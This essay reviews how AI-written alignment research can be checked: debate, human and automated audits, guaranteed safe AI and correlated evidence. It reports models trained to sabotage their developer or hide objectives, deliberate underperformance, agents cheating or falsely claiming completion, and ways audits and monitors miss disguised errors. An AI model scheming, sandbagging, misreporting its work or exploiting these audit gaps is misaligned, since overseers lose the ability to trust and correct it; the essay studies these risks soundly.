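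Suppose one debater claims that a training method has made a model honest, and the judge cannot read all 10,000 test transcripts. The opponent can cite the one transcript in which the model lied, and the judge needs to read only that one. The debate proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues supported this with an argument from the theory of computation. A judge who can do only short calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most theorists believe is much larger. The judge can do this because the debate follows only the disputed part of an argument. If every claim rests on two smaller claims, an argument with 20 levels has about a million claims at the bottom. At each level the opponent picks which of the two claims to dispute,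 so after 20 rounds the judge has to check just one.

The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with as much computing power as they need, and that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Real debaters have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts debate among the most promising ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. It also lists a known difficulty, the "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which a dishonest system stops an honest one from efficiently pointing out the dishonest system's mistakes.

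A dishonest debater might present a 1,000-step argument that contains one wrong step, without knowing which step it is. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the wrong step. If it challenges a step at random, it will nearly always challenge a correct one and lose. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true claims need long arguments.

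*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a version of debate in which one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, states how probable each one is. The prover can then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. This continues until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

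The estimator no longer has to locate the bad step, because it can lower its confidence in every step slightly. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9 per cent and treats them as independent, the probability that all of them hold is only 37 per cent. The prover can't easily show that any single estimate is wrong, because it can't locate the error either.

But the same small doubts would also defeat an honest argument that needed all 1,000 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. How useful this result is for alignment research depends on how many true and important claims have stable arguments that an AI can find. The proof doesn't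 establish how many do, and it still relies on people to judge the simplest claims correctly.

Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which is more cautious. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions in a debate will also be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the model a laboratory wants to deploy. Debate still helps if these questions are easier to judge than the original one, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. They also doubt that existing versions of debate can combine correlated findings into one safety assessment.

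### Experiments with debate

In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a small program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the picture. It was correct 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose which pixels to reveal.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and a tool checked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. Language-model judges were right 76 per cent of the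 time with a debate and 48 per cent without either.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, and the judges became more accurate. This is the opposite of Goodhart drift, at least within the range they tried, because the debater defending the wrong answer also faced a more persuasive opponent.

Later results were more mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider set of tasks, including mathematics and programming, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On every task, debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate also did better than the judging model answering alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

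This makes the short-story result look less encouraging for automated alignment research. A judge who hasn't read a story lacks facts, which a confirmed quotation supplies. A laboratory reviewing an AAR's paper may have every log but lack the skill to see what is wrong with the experiment, which is closer to the cases where debate did not reliably help.

### When author and verifier share blind spots

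Debate gives the second AI a reason to report faults, but that AI can report only the faults it can find. This is a serious limit when the author and the verifier are copies of one model, or were trained on similar data. Suppose an AAR makes 100 errors in a draft, then fixes the 90 it can recognise. A second copy of the same model may find none of the other 10. A verifier that also recognises 90 per cent of errors, but misses different ones, would find about nine. Both verifiers would have found about 90 errors in the original draft, so testing them on it would not reveal this difference.

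Training can make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared weights, data and training processes will make AI errors more alike, but they did not measure the effect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. These results come mostly from benchmark questions, and errors in research may overlap more or less.

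A shared blind spot can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Many researchers use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence which filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly, because the filter removes whatever the judge would flag. Harmful answers that neither model detects pass the filter and don't count against the score. The same concern applies to audits in which one language model probes another, such as those run with Anthropic's Petri tool.

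Using a verifier from another company should help somewhat, and human attackers probably help more, since people still find failures that automated attacks miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring part of the problem by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to catch them with AI assistance. This would estimate the false-acceptance rate for errors that somebody thought to plant. If one model both plants the errors and looks for them, the estimate will probably be too low, because the model can't deliberately plant an error that it doesn't recognise as one.

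## Do held-out human audits catch what scores miss?

People won't share all of a language model's blind spots, and experts who examine finished work find serious faults that automatic measures missed. But experts often disagree, there are too few of them to read everything, and each verdict that reaches the researcher makes the next one less informative.

### How an audit wears out

An audit stops being held-out once the researcher learns what the auditors look for. Suppose a panel rejects an AAR's honesty study for lacking a control group and tells the agent why. The agent's next study will include one. This improves the work if the agent understood the complaint, but if it learned only that this panel looks for control groups, it may add a meaningless one. The panel can then no longer rely on a missing control group as a sign of careless work.

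A bare pass or fail reveals much less to the agent than a written review. The leaderboard studies' bound on leaked feedback quantifies this for a test with thousands of examples, but it guarantees nothing for a panel that makes one overall judgement. Once the agent has seen a panel's reasons, a cautious laboratory would use new auditors for the final decision, just as it would use a new attacker.

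Training an agent on human approval does more damage. Over thousands of verdicts, training moves the agent towards whatever reviewers approve, including work whose faults they miss. An agent can't adapt to a verdict that arrives after it has finished, so approval from the same reviewers, applying the same standards, would be better evidence in that case.

### Papers judged by the people who knew the question

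In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had humans judge an AI agent's research only after it was finished. They took research questions from two papers that were under review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data has shifted away from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing credit and web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

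The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One wrote that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. A program that only checked whether the code ran would have missed both faults.

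The agents had also consulted automatic reviewers while they worked. One, a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same complaints as the experts but mixed the most serious ones with minor points. The research agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and kept the weak experiments. Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

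The agents' own reviewer usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents may have revised their papers to satisfy it, or it may have been lenient from the start, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic reviewer could speed up progress if developers used it to train research agents. It would then no longer be an independent check. They also point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether this reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

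Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who ran the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. But the reviewers' objections were specific, and Kirgis and colleagues saw most of the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

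### Code that passed its tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked whether the maintainers of the software in SWE-bench Verified would accept the fixes that pass the benchmark's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them which patches were human-written.

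The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human patches. METR therefore reported each model's result as a share of that figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. The models' adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

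Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover. Others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. The gap was similar when METR counted every patch that maintainers rated as more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain it.

The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When it checked failed patches for 27 problems, it found one problem where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that such tests can be too strict, because programmers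 write them to check one particular change. If this is common, METR's acceptance rates for the models are too low, though the maintainers' objections to patches that passed would still apply.

### Would another panel agree?

METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. NeurIPS has twice measured this kind of inconsistency by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

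| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |

In 2021 the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35 per cent. Most of the agreement was about rejections. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

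Stricter selection made the choice more arbitrary. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

They also checked how many citations the papers had seven years later. Scores didn't correlate with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, not correctness. Agreement between committees doesn't establish correctness either. As they point out, two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree and still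 choose badly.

This is more encouraging for a gate than for a conference, because a gate can still serve its purpose if it rejects some good work, as long as it stops bad work. A laboratory could require two independent panels to pass each result. Applied to the 2021 papers, this rule would have reduced acceptances from about 200 to 99.

NeurIPS did the opposite and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. The organisers rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had accepted each of them. A committee can therefore pass work with a fault that others consider fatal. Committees also judge novelty and general interest, on which sensible people differ. Auditors might agree more often if they only had to decide whether a paper's experiments support its conclusion, but neither experiment tested this.

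### Auditing games

The NeurIPS experiments can't establish which committee was right, but an auditing game can establish whether auditors are right, because one team builds a fault into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how its developers rewarded it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a later game by Taylor and colleagues, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors could not identify those models from their inputs and outputs alone.

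Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five versions of Claude and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic. The company's Petri tool produced about 2,100 test conversations and a summary report. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he judged all five correctly.

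Petri's reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the averages didn't show this because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Labelling the five models by coin toss would get them all right one time in 32. Bowman had concrete examples of sabotage, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but it comes from one auditor in one game. The sabotaging models were also easy to catch because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide the sabotage. In one conversation, a model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

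Each person can play a given game only once, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that there are too few experts to run enough games for reliable statistics. AI auditors can start afresh each time. In the game Marks and colleagues designed, a single AI agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game.

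Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI auditor could make ten guesses per attempt. It named the right behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. The average was 22 per cent on the hardest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. Such games can show which tools help, but a laboratory that replaces its human auditors with AI ones is again exposed to shared blind spots.

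### What a sample can establish

Kirgis and colleagues say that each expert review takes days of an expert's time, which is why they studied only two papers. In 2021, NeurIPS needed more than 8,000 reviewers and four months to handle 9,122 submissions. A fleet of agents that submits a couple of hundred findings every 16 hours, like the one mentioned earlier, would produce as many findings in about a month. A finding is usually shorter than a paper, but a laboratory is unlikely to have thousands of qualified auditors.

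The laboratory could instead audit a random sample. Suppose that auditors check 60 findings out of 10,000 and all 60 are sound. If 5 per cent of the 10,000 were bad, this would happen less than one time in 20, so the laboratory can be fairly confident that the true share is lower. But there could still be almost 500 bad findings. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent are bad, the auditors would have to check about 2,600 findings and find no bad ones.

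Random sampling also offers little protection when one result matters more than the rest. If a decision to deploy a model rests on a single flawed finding among the 10,000, a sample of 60 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. The laboratory should check such findings in full, and people rather than agents should identify them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the key papers for review, the laboratory has to trust the agent's judgement about what matters.

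Auditors can do better than a random sample if they have a way to choose which conversations to read. If one conversation in 100 shows sabotage, a random sample of 60 will include an example only 45 per cent of the time. Bowman read the conversations that Petri had scored as most worrying, which worked because Petri could detect sabotage in a single conversation. It would not have helped with a kind of sabotage that Petri misses.

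All these calculations assume that auditors recognise a bad finding when they read it. If they notice only one bad finding in five, 60 clean verdicts are compatible with about 24 per cent of the findings being bad. If they never notice a certain kind of fault, they could read all 10,000 findings without learning how common it is.

### The errors that survive

Reviewers remove the errors they notice, so most of the errors that remain are ones they are bad at noticing. Suppose an agent produces 100 flawed findings. Eighty have ordinary errors, which reviewers notice 90 per cent of the time, and 20 have subtle errors, which they notice 10 per cent of the time. The reviewers reject 74 findings. Of the 26 that pass, 18 have subtle errors, so the subtle share rises from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent.

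Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes this worse. Suppose the agent in the example learns to stop making ordinary faults. Rejections fall from 74 to 2, but the number of flawed findings that pass falls only from 26 to 18. The research has improved, but the laboratory may wrongly conclude from the drop in rejections that it has nearly solved the problem. If the agent instead learns to avoid only 60 of the ordinary faults and to disguise the other 20 as subtle ones, reviewers reject 4 findings and pass 36 flawed ones, which is 10 more than before training.

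Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often training teaches models to disguise their errors. They acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. They cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time. Testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. Reviewers of new alignment research don't have an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues expect that a large volume of AI-written work will push people to review faster and miss more.

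They suggest testing reviewers on problems with known answers. Non-experts, with and without a particular kind of help, could judge work that an expert can grade reliably. Researchers could also use completed projects whose results are too recent to be in the model's training data. Either method would let a laboratory estimate how many errors its auditors miss, at least for faults that an expert or a later experiment can expose.

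## If the check holds, does distortion move to the specification and the choice of problem?

Even if a laboratory's checker were perfectly sound, someone would still have to write the specification, choose the problems and decide what the accepted results show as a whole. The relocation claim is that the distortion seen on leaderboards would reappear in these three tasks. There is good evidence for this in writing specifications and some evidence in choosing problems, but the case for distortion in the overall conclusion rests mostly on argument.

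### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the most ambitious plan for using proof in AI safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a serious failure that an attacker later finds. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, which would need three components.

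- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

An invented example shows why the world model is needed. A small network recommends a daily dose of a painkiller, in grams, from a patient's weight *w* (40 to 120 kilograms) and a pain score *s* (0 to 10). It computes

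dose = 1 + max(0, 0.02*w* − 0.4) + 0.2 × max(0, *s* − 5)

The weight term reaches its maximum of 2 at 120 kilograms, and the pain term reaches its maximum of 1 at a score of 10. This proves that the dose never exceeds 4 grams for any permitted weight and pain score.

The proof doesn't show that the advice is safe. Four grams might injure someone with a damaged liver, or someone who already takes a cold remedy containing the same drug, and the network's inputs include neither fact. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish properties that relate inputs to outputs, such as the 4-gram limit, from properties that relate inputs to outcomes, such as the patient's health. To prove a property of the second kind, the verifier needs a model of the patient's body, their other medicines and what they do with the advice.

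The alignment claim, that the system honestly recommends what it thinks is best for the patient, is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands how the network works.

Max Tegmark, one of the paper's co-authors, describes a proof his group completed in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, and calls it a toy example. The group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into ordinary Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition. It covers only the extracted code, so anyone still using the original network needs another reason to think the two always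 agree.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of the difficulty. "Harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. There is often a proxy that is easier to define, but they warn that Goodhart's law then applies to the specification, and a perfect verifier would not prevent this. A specification for a capable AI may therefore have to be very accurate.

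Their framework does remove one source of pressure found on leaderboards, where a higher score is always better. It requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that the system gains nothing by going further. But an agent told to find the cheapest design that meets a safety specification still has a reason to search for designs that only just meet it, which are the most likely to exploit gaps in the specification.

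"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. At level 7, the specification encodes everything that people might want in every context. The paper's most practical examples are near the lower end, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

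Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can protect against the threats people worry about most. Engineers used it to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the failure of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved nothing about the landing, or about whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

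Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

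Misinformation is also hard to define. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so a modeller would not know whose mind to simulate. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, and it is unclear whether a specification should count that as misinformation.

One reader objects that Dickson attacks a bigger claim than the paper makes, since proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens does not require simulating a body. This is partly right, but Dickson also quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, and his criticism applies to that. The narrower proof is more feasible because its specification replaces "harmful" with a list of known pathogens. That specification covers less of what people wanted, since it leaves out any virus that somebody invents later.

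A commenter under Dickson's post shows that the same thing happens in pure software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that property concerns only the program. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of harmless-looking requests. That depends on every system the program might touch, and nobody has a list of the ways those systems can fail.

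### The reply from its proponents

Nora Ammann, another co-author, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that any guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect. But a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and a proof that needs only this limit will hold. Such models are called sound overapproximations, because they allow for everything that could happen and probably for some things that couldn't. They also don't need complete data about the starting conditions.

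She adds that guarantees need not be all or nothing. A proof could show that the chance of failure is at most 1 per cent. A monitor could then compare the running system with the model's predictions and switch to a cautious backup if they diverge.

Developers can also limit how long a guarantee has to last. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy provably safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1 per cent per day, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 97 per cent over 30 days but only about 69 per cent over a year. A laboratory could therefore approve a system for a month, then verify it again. However, the calculation depends on a trustworthy value for ε, which a proof inside the model cannot provide.

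Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by overapproximation, which means giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check them all. This method works well for temperatures, but less well for people. If the set is too narrow, it will miss what somebody really does. If it is wide enough to include every way a person might react to a message, it will include disastrous reactions to nearly any message, and the verifier will reject nearly every message. A critic of Ammann's post asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. The proposal has no worked example of either.

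Two of the proponents' other arguments are stronger. Ammann points out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help with specifications, for example by finding cases in which two candidate definitions of harm give different answers. But someone still has to decide which answer is right in each case.

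Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied to Dickson's post that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to prove things about systems built without that aim. He said he was focusing on securing infrastructure against attacks by AI. This is a reasonable place to start because hardware and cryptography have fairly exact requirements. Another commenter noted that securing infrastructure would be only a partial solution, because an AI with bad goals could act outside the protected infrastructure.

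### What ARIA did next

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this plan since 2024, first under Dalrymple and now under Ammann. ARIA originally wanted its Safeguarded AI programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

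The programme has since changed direction, for two reasons that Ammann gives in the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. AI progress was faster than expected, so the agency moved £18 million set aside for training models into tools for writing and checking formal proofs. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers also seemed less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

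The programme's first area of application is cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. An earlier DARPA programme had shown that formal verification could make software meaningfully more secure. ARIA (2025) says it also chose cybersecurity because feedback is faster in information technology.

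Neither reason is an admission that harm is impossible to specify, and the programme still plans to model physical systems such as power grids. But its leaders did move towards problems with clearer requirements and quicker feedback, as the relocation claim predicts. They also had good grounds for the move, since secure software is useful and AI has made software easier to attack.

The new thesis also treats specifications as the work where people are most needed. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One strand of the programme builds tools to help people write specifications and look for hidden assumptions in them. Another studies how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks. The proponents see much the same difficulty as the critics do, but are more hopeful about solving it.

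Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. A secure phone limits what a misaligned AI can do to the phone, but provides no evidence about whether the AI is misaligned.

### The Erdős problems

Mathematics is a good place to test how reliable checking affects the choice of problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, has collected on a website. The problems vary widely in difficulty, and mathematicians can check proposed proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. In late 2025, AI companies and amateurs began to work through the list.

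The first widely reported success was a misunderstanding. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as "open", replied that the model had found existing papers he did not know about. The label meant only that he was unaware of a solution. The literature search was useful, but the executive had taken "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problems.

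The next month Aristotle, a proving system made by the company Harmonic, produced a correct Lean proof for problem 124, which asks whether sums of certain powers cover all large whole numbers. But it had proved an easier version of the problem. Erdős had stated the problem in several papers and mistakenly left out an important condition in some of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. The harder version remained open.

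Problem 728 had a flawed statement too. Users of the website worked out what Erdős and his co-authors had probably meant, and in January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved that version with little human help. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who has followed this work closely, accepted the result as a solution in the spirit of the original question. Repairing the specification took people who understood why the question was interesting.

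Feng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they used a research agent built on Google's Gemini to attempt the 700 problems then marked as open. Experts were able to grade 200 of the candidate solutions that passed an automatic filter.

| Result | Candidate solutions |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that missed the point of the problem | 50 |
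| Correct, and for the intended problem | 13 |

A perfect check of the reasoning would have removed the 137 wrong answers and passed the other 63, but about four in five of those 63 did not answer the intended problem. The agent chose its own reading of each problem, so formal statements written in advance by experts would have prevented some of these misreadings. Even so, this is direct evidence that misreadings can make up most of the answers that pass such a check. For 8 of the 13 answers that did address the intended problem, the existing literature already contained a solution.

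In his public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, Tao warns about selection bias. A few of the problems are famous and extremely hard, but many others have received little attention, and some of these are easy enough for current tools. People also report successes more readily than failures. A list of solved problems therefore cannot show how often AI succeeds, or how it would do on the problems mathematicians care about most. Feng and colleagues avoided part of this bias by trying every open problem, and they concluded that the ones they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

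These results come from one winter, and AI systems have become much better at mathematics since, so the difficulty of the problems they solved then is a poor guide to what they can solve now. The selection effect is likely to last longer. If agents try every problem on a list, they will solve the ones that are easiest for them, and a count of solutions will give each the same weight. The Erdős record shows that AI successes came disproportionately from a part of the list that people had neglected, not that mathematicians abandoned deeper questions. Solving neglected problems is a benefit as long as nobody mistakes it for progress on the rest of the list.

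### Does checkable work free people for the rest?

Alignment research has no list of 700 agreed questions. A laboratory that rewards agents for accepted results will tend to get more work on questions a gate can check, just as a benchmark attracts work on whatever it scores. Defenders of gates reasonably reply that if agents take over the checkable work, people will have more time for everything else. Carlsmith's plan to start by automating experimental work depends partly on this.

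Whether distortion moves to the specification and the choice of problem depends on how much new judgement the agents' output requires. Suppose six members of a ten-person team run experiments and four interpret the results. If agents take over the experiments, all ten can interpret results, and the team has 2.5 times as much time for judgement. But if the agents also produce 50 times as many results, each result gets a twentieth as much attention as before. The team would do better to ask for fewer results and choose them more carefully.

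The reply also depends on managers reassigning people to the harder questions. They might instead hire fewer people or ask for more work that shows measurable progress. No study yet compares how laboratories allocate researchers before and after they automate checkable work. On present evidence, crowding is a plausible risk that a laboratory can guard against, for example by reserving staff and computing power for questions that have no verification gate.

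Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which people choose the metrics and agents optimise against them, and a later stage in which agents may propose the metrics too. A flaw in one of those metrics would then affect every study that used it, however carefully a checker examined each study.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

The final step is to decide what a body of accepted research shows. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty.

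Part of the difficulty is that nobody can measure alignment directly. Developers can improve a coding model by training it, testing it on code and trying again, but they cannot safely test alignment by putting a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and seeing whether it does. They have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, or smaller models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the real system.

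The papers may also share an assumption, as in Bowkis and colleagues' case of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. Further papers can then add little, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that before reading any papers, the laboratory thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the new model is scheming. Each study has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing suspicious if the model is honest, and a 30 per cent chance if it is scheming. A clean result is three times as likely from an honest model, so each clean result from an independent study divides the odds of scheming by 3. Ten clean results divide them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.002 per cent.

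Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, whether or not the model is scheming. If it is false, the studies cannot detect scheming, and a scheming model is as likely as an honest one to get a clean result. After *n* clean results, the odds of scheming are

0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ + 0.1

to 1. The first term shrinks quickly as papers accumulate, but the second never does.

| Clean papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability if they share the doubtful theory |
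|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 9.1% |

A laboratory that wrongly treats ten papers as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 5,000. Another 90 papers of the same kind would not help, but one equally informative study that does not rely on the theory would reduce the risk from 9.1 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. Better evidence for the theory would help even more. If the chance that the theory is false fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the risk after ten papers would be about 1 per cent.

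This calculation is much easier than the real task because it has only one shared assumption, and the laboratory knows what it is. Bowkis and colleagues expect some connections to remain unknown, and point out that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Suppose that each of three papers is wrong half the time, and that the number of wrong papers is always odd. All three are then wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were independent. Comparing the papers in pairs would never reveal this, because any two of them look independent.

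People who write safety cases for other industries have faced similar problems. Some use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which evidence depends on which assumptions, with a probability for each link. Bowkis and colleagues think these could help, although someone still has to know about a link to draw it. They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. These would be easier for people to check and leave fewer connections to trace.

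The arithmetic is certain, but nobody has yet measured how strongly errors correlate across a real body of automated alignment research, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### No safe feedback loop

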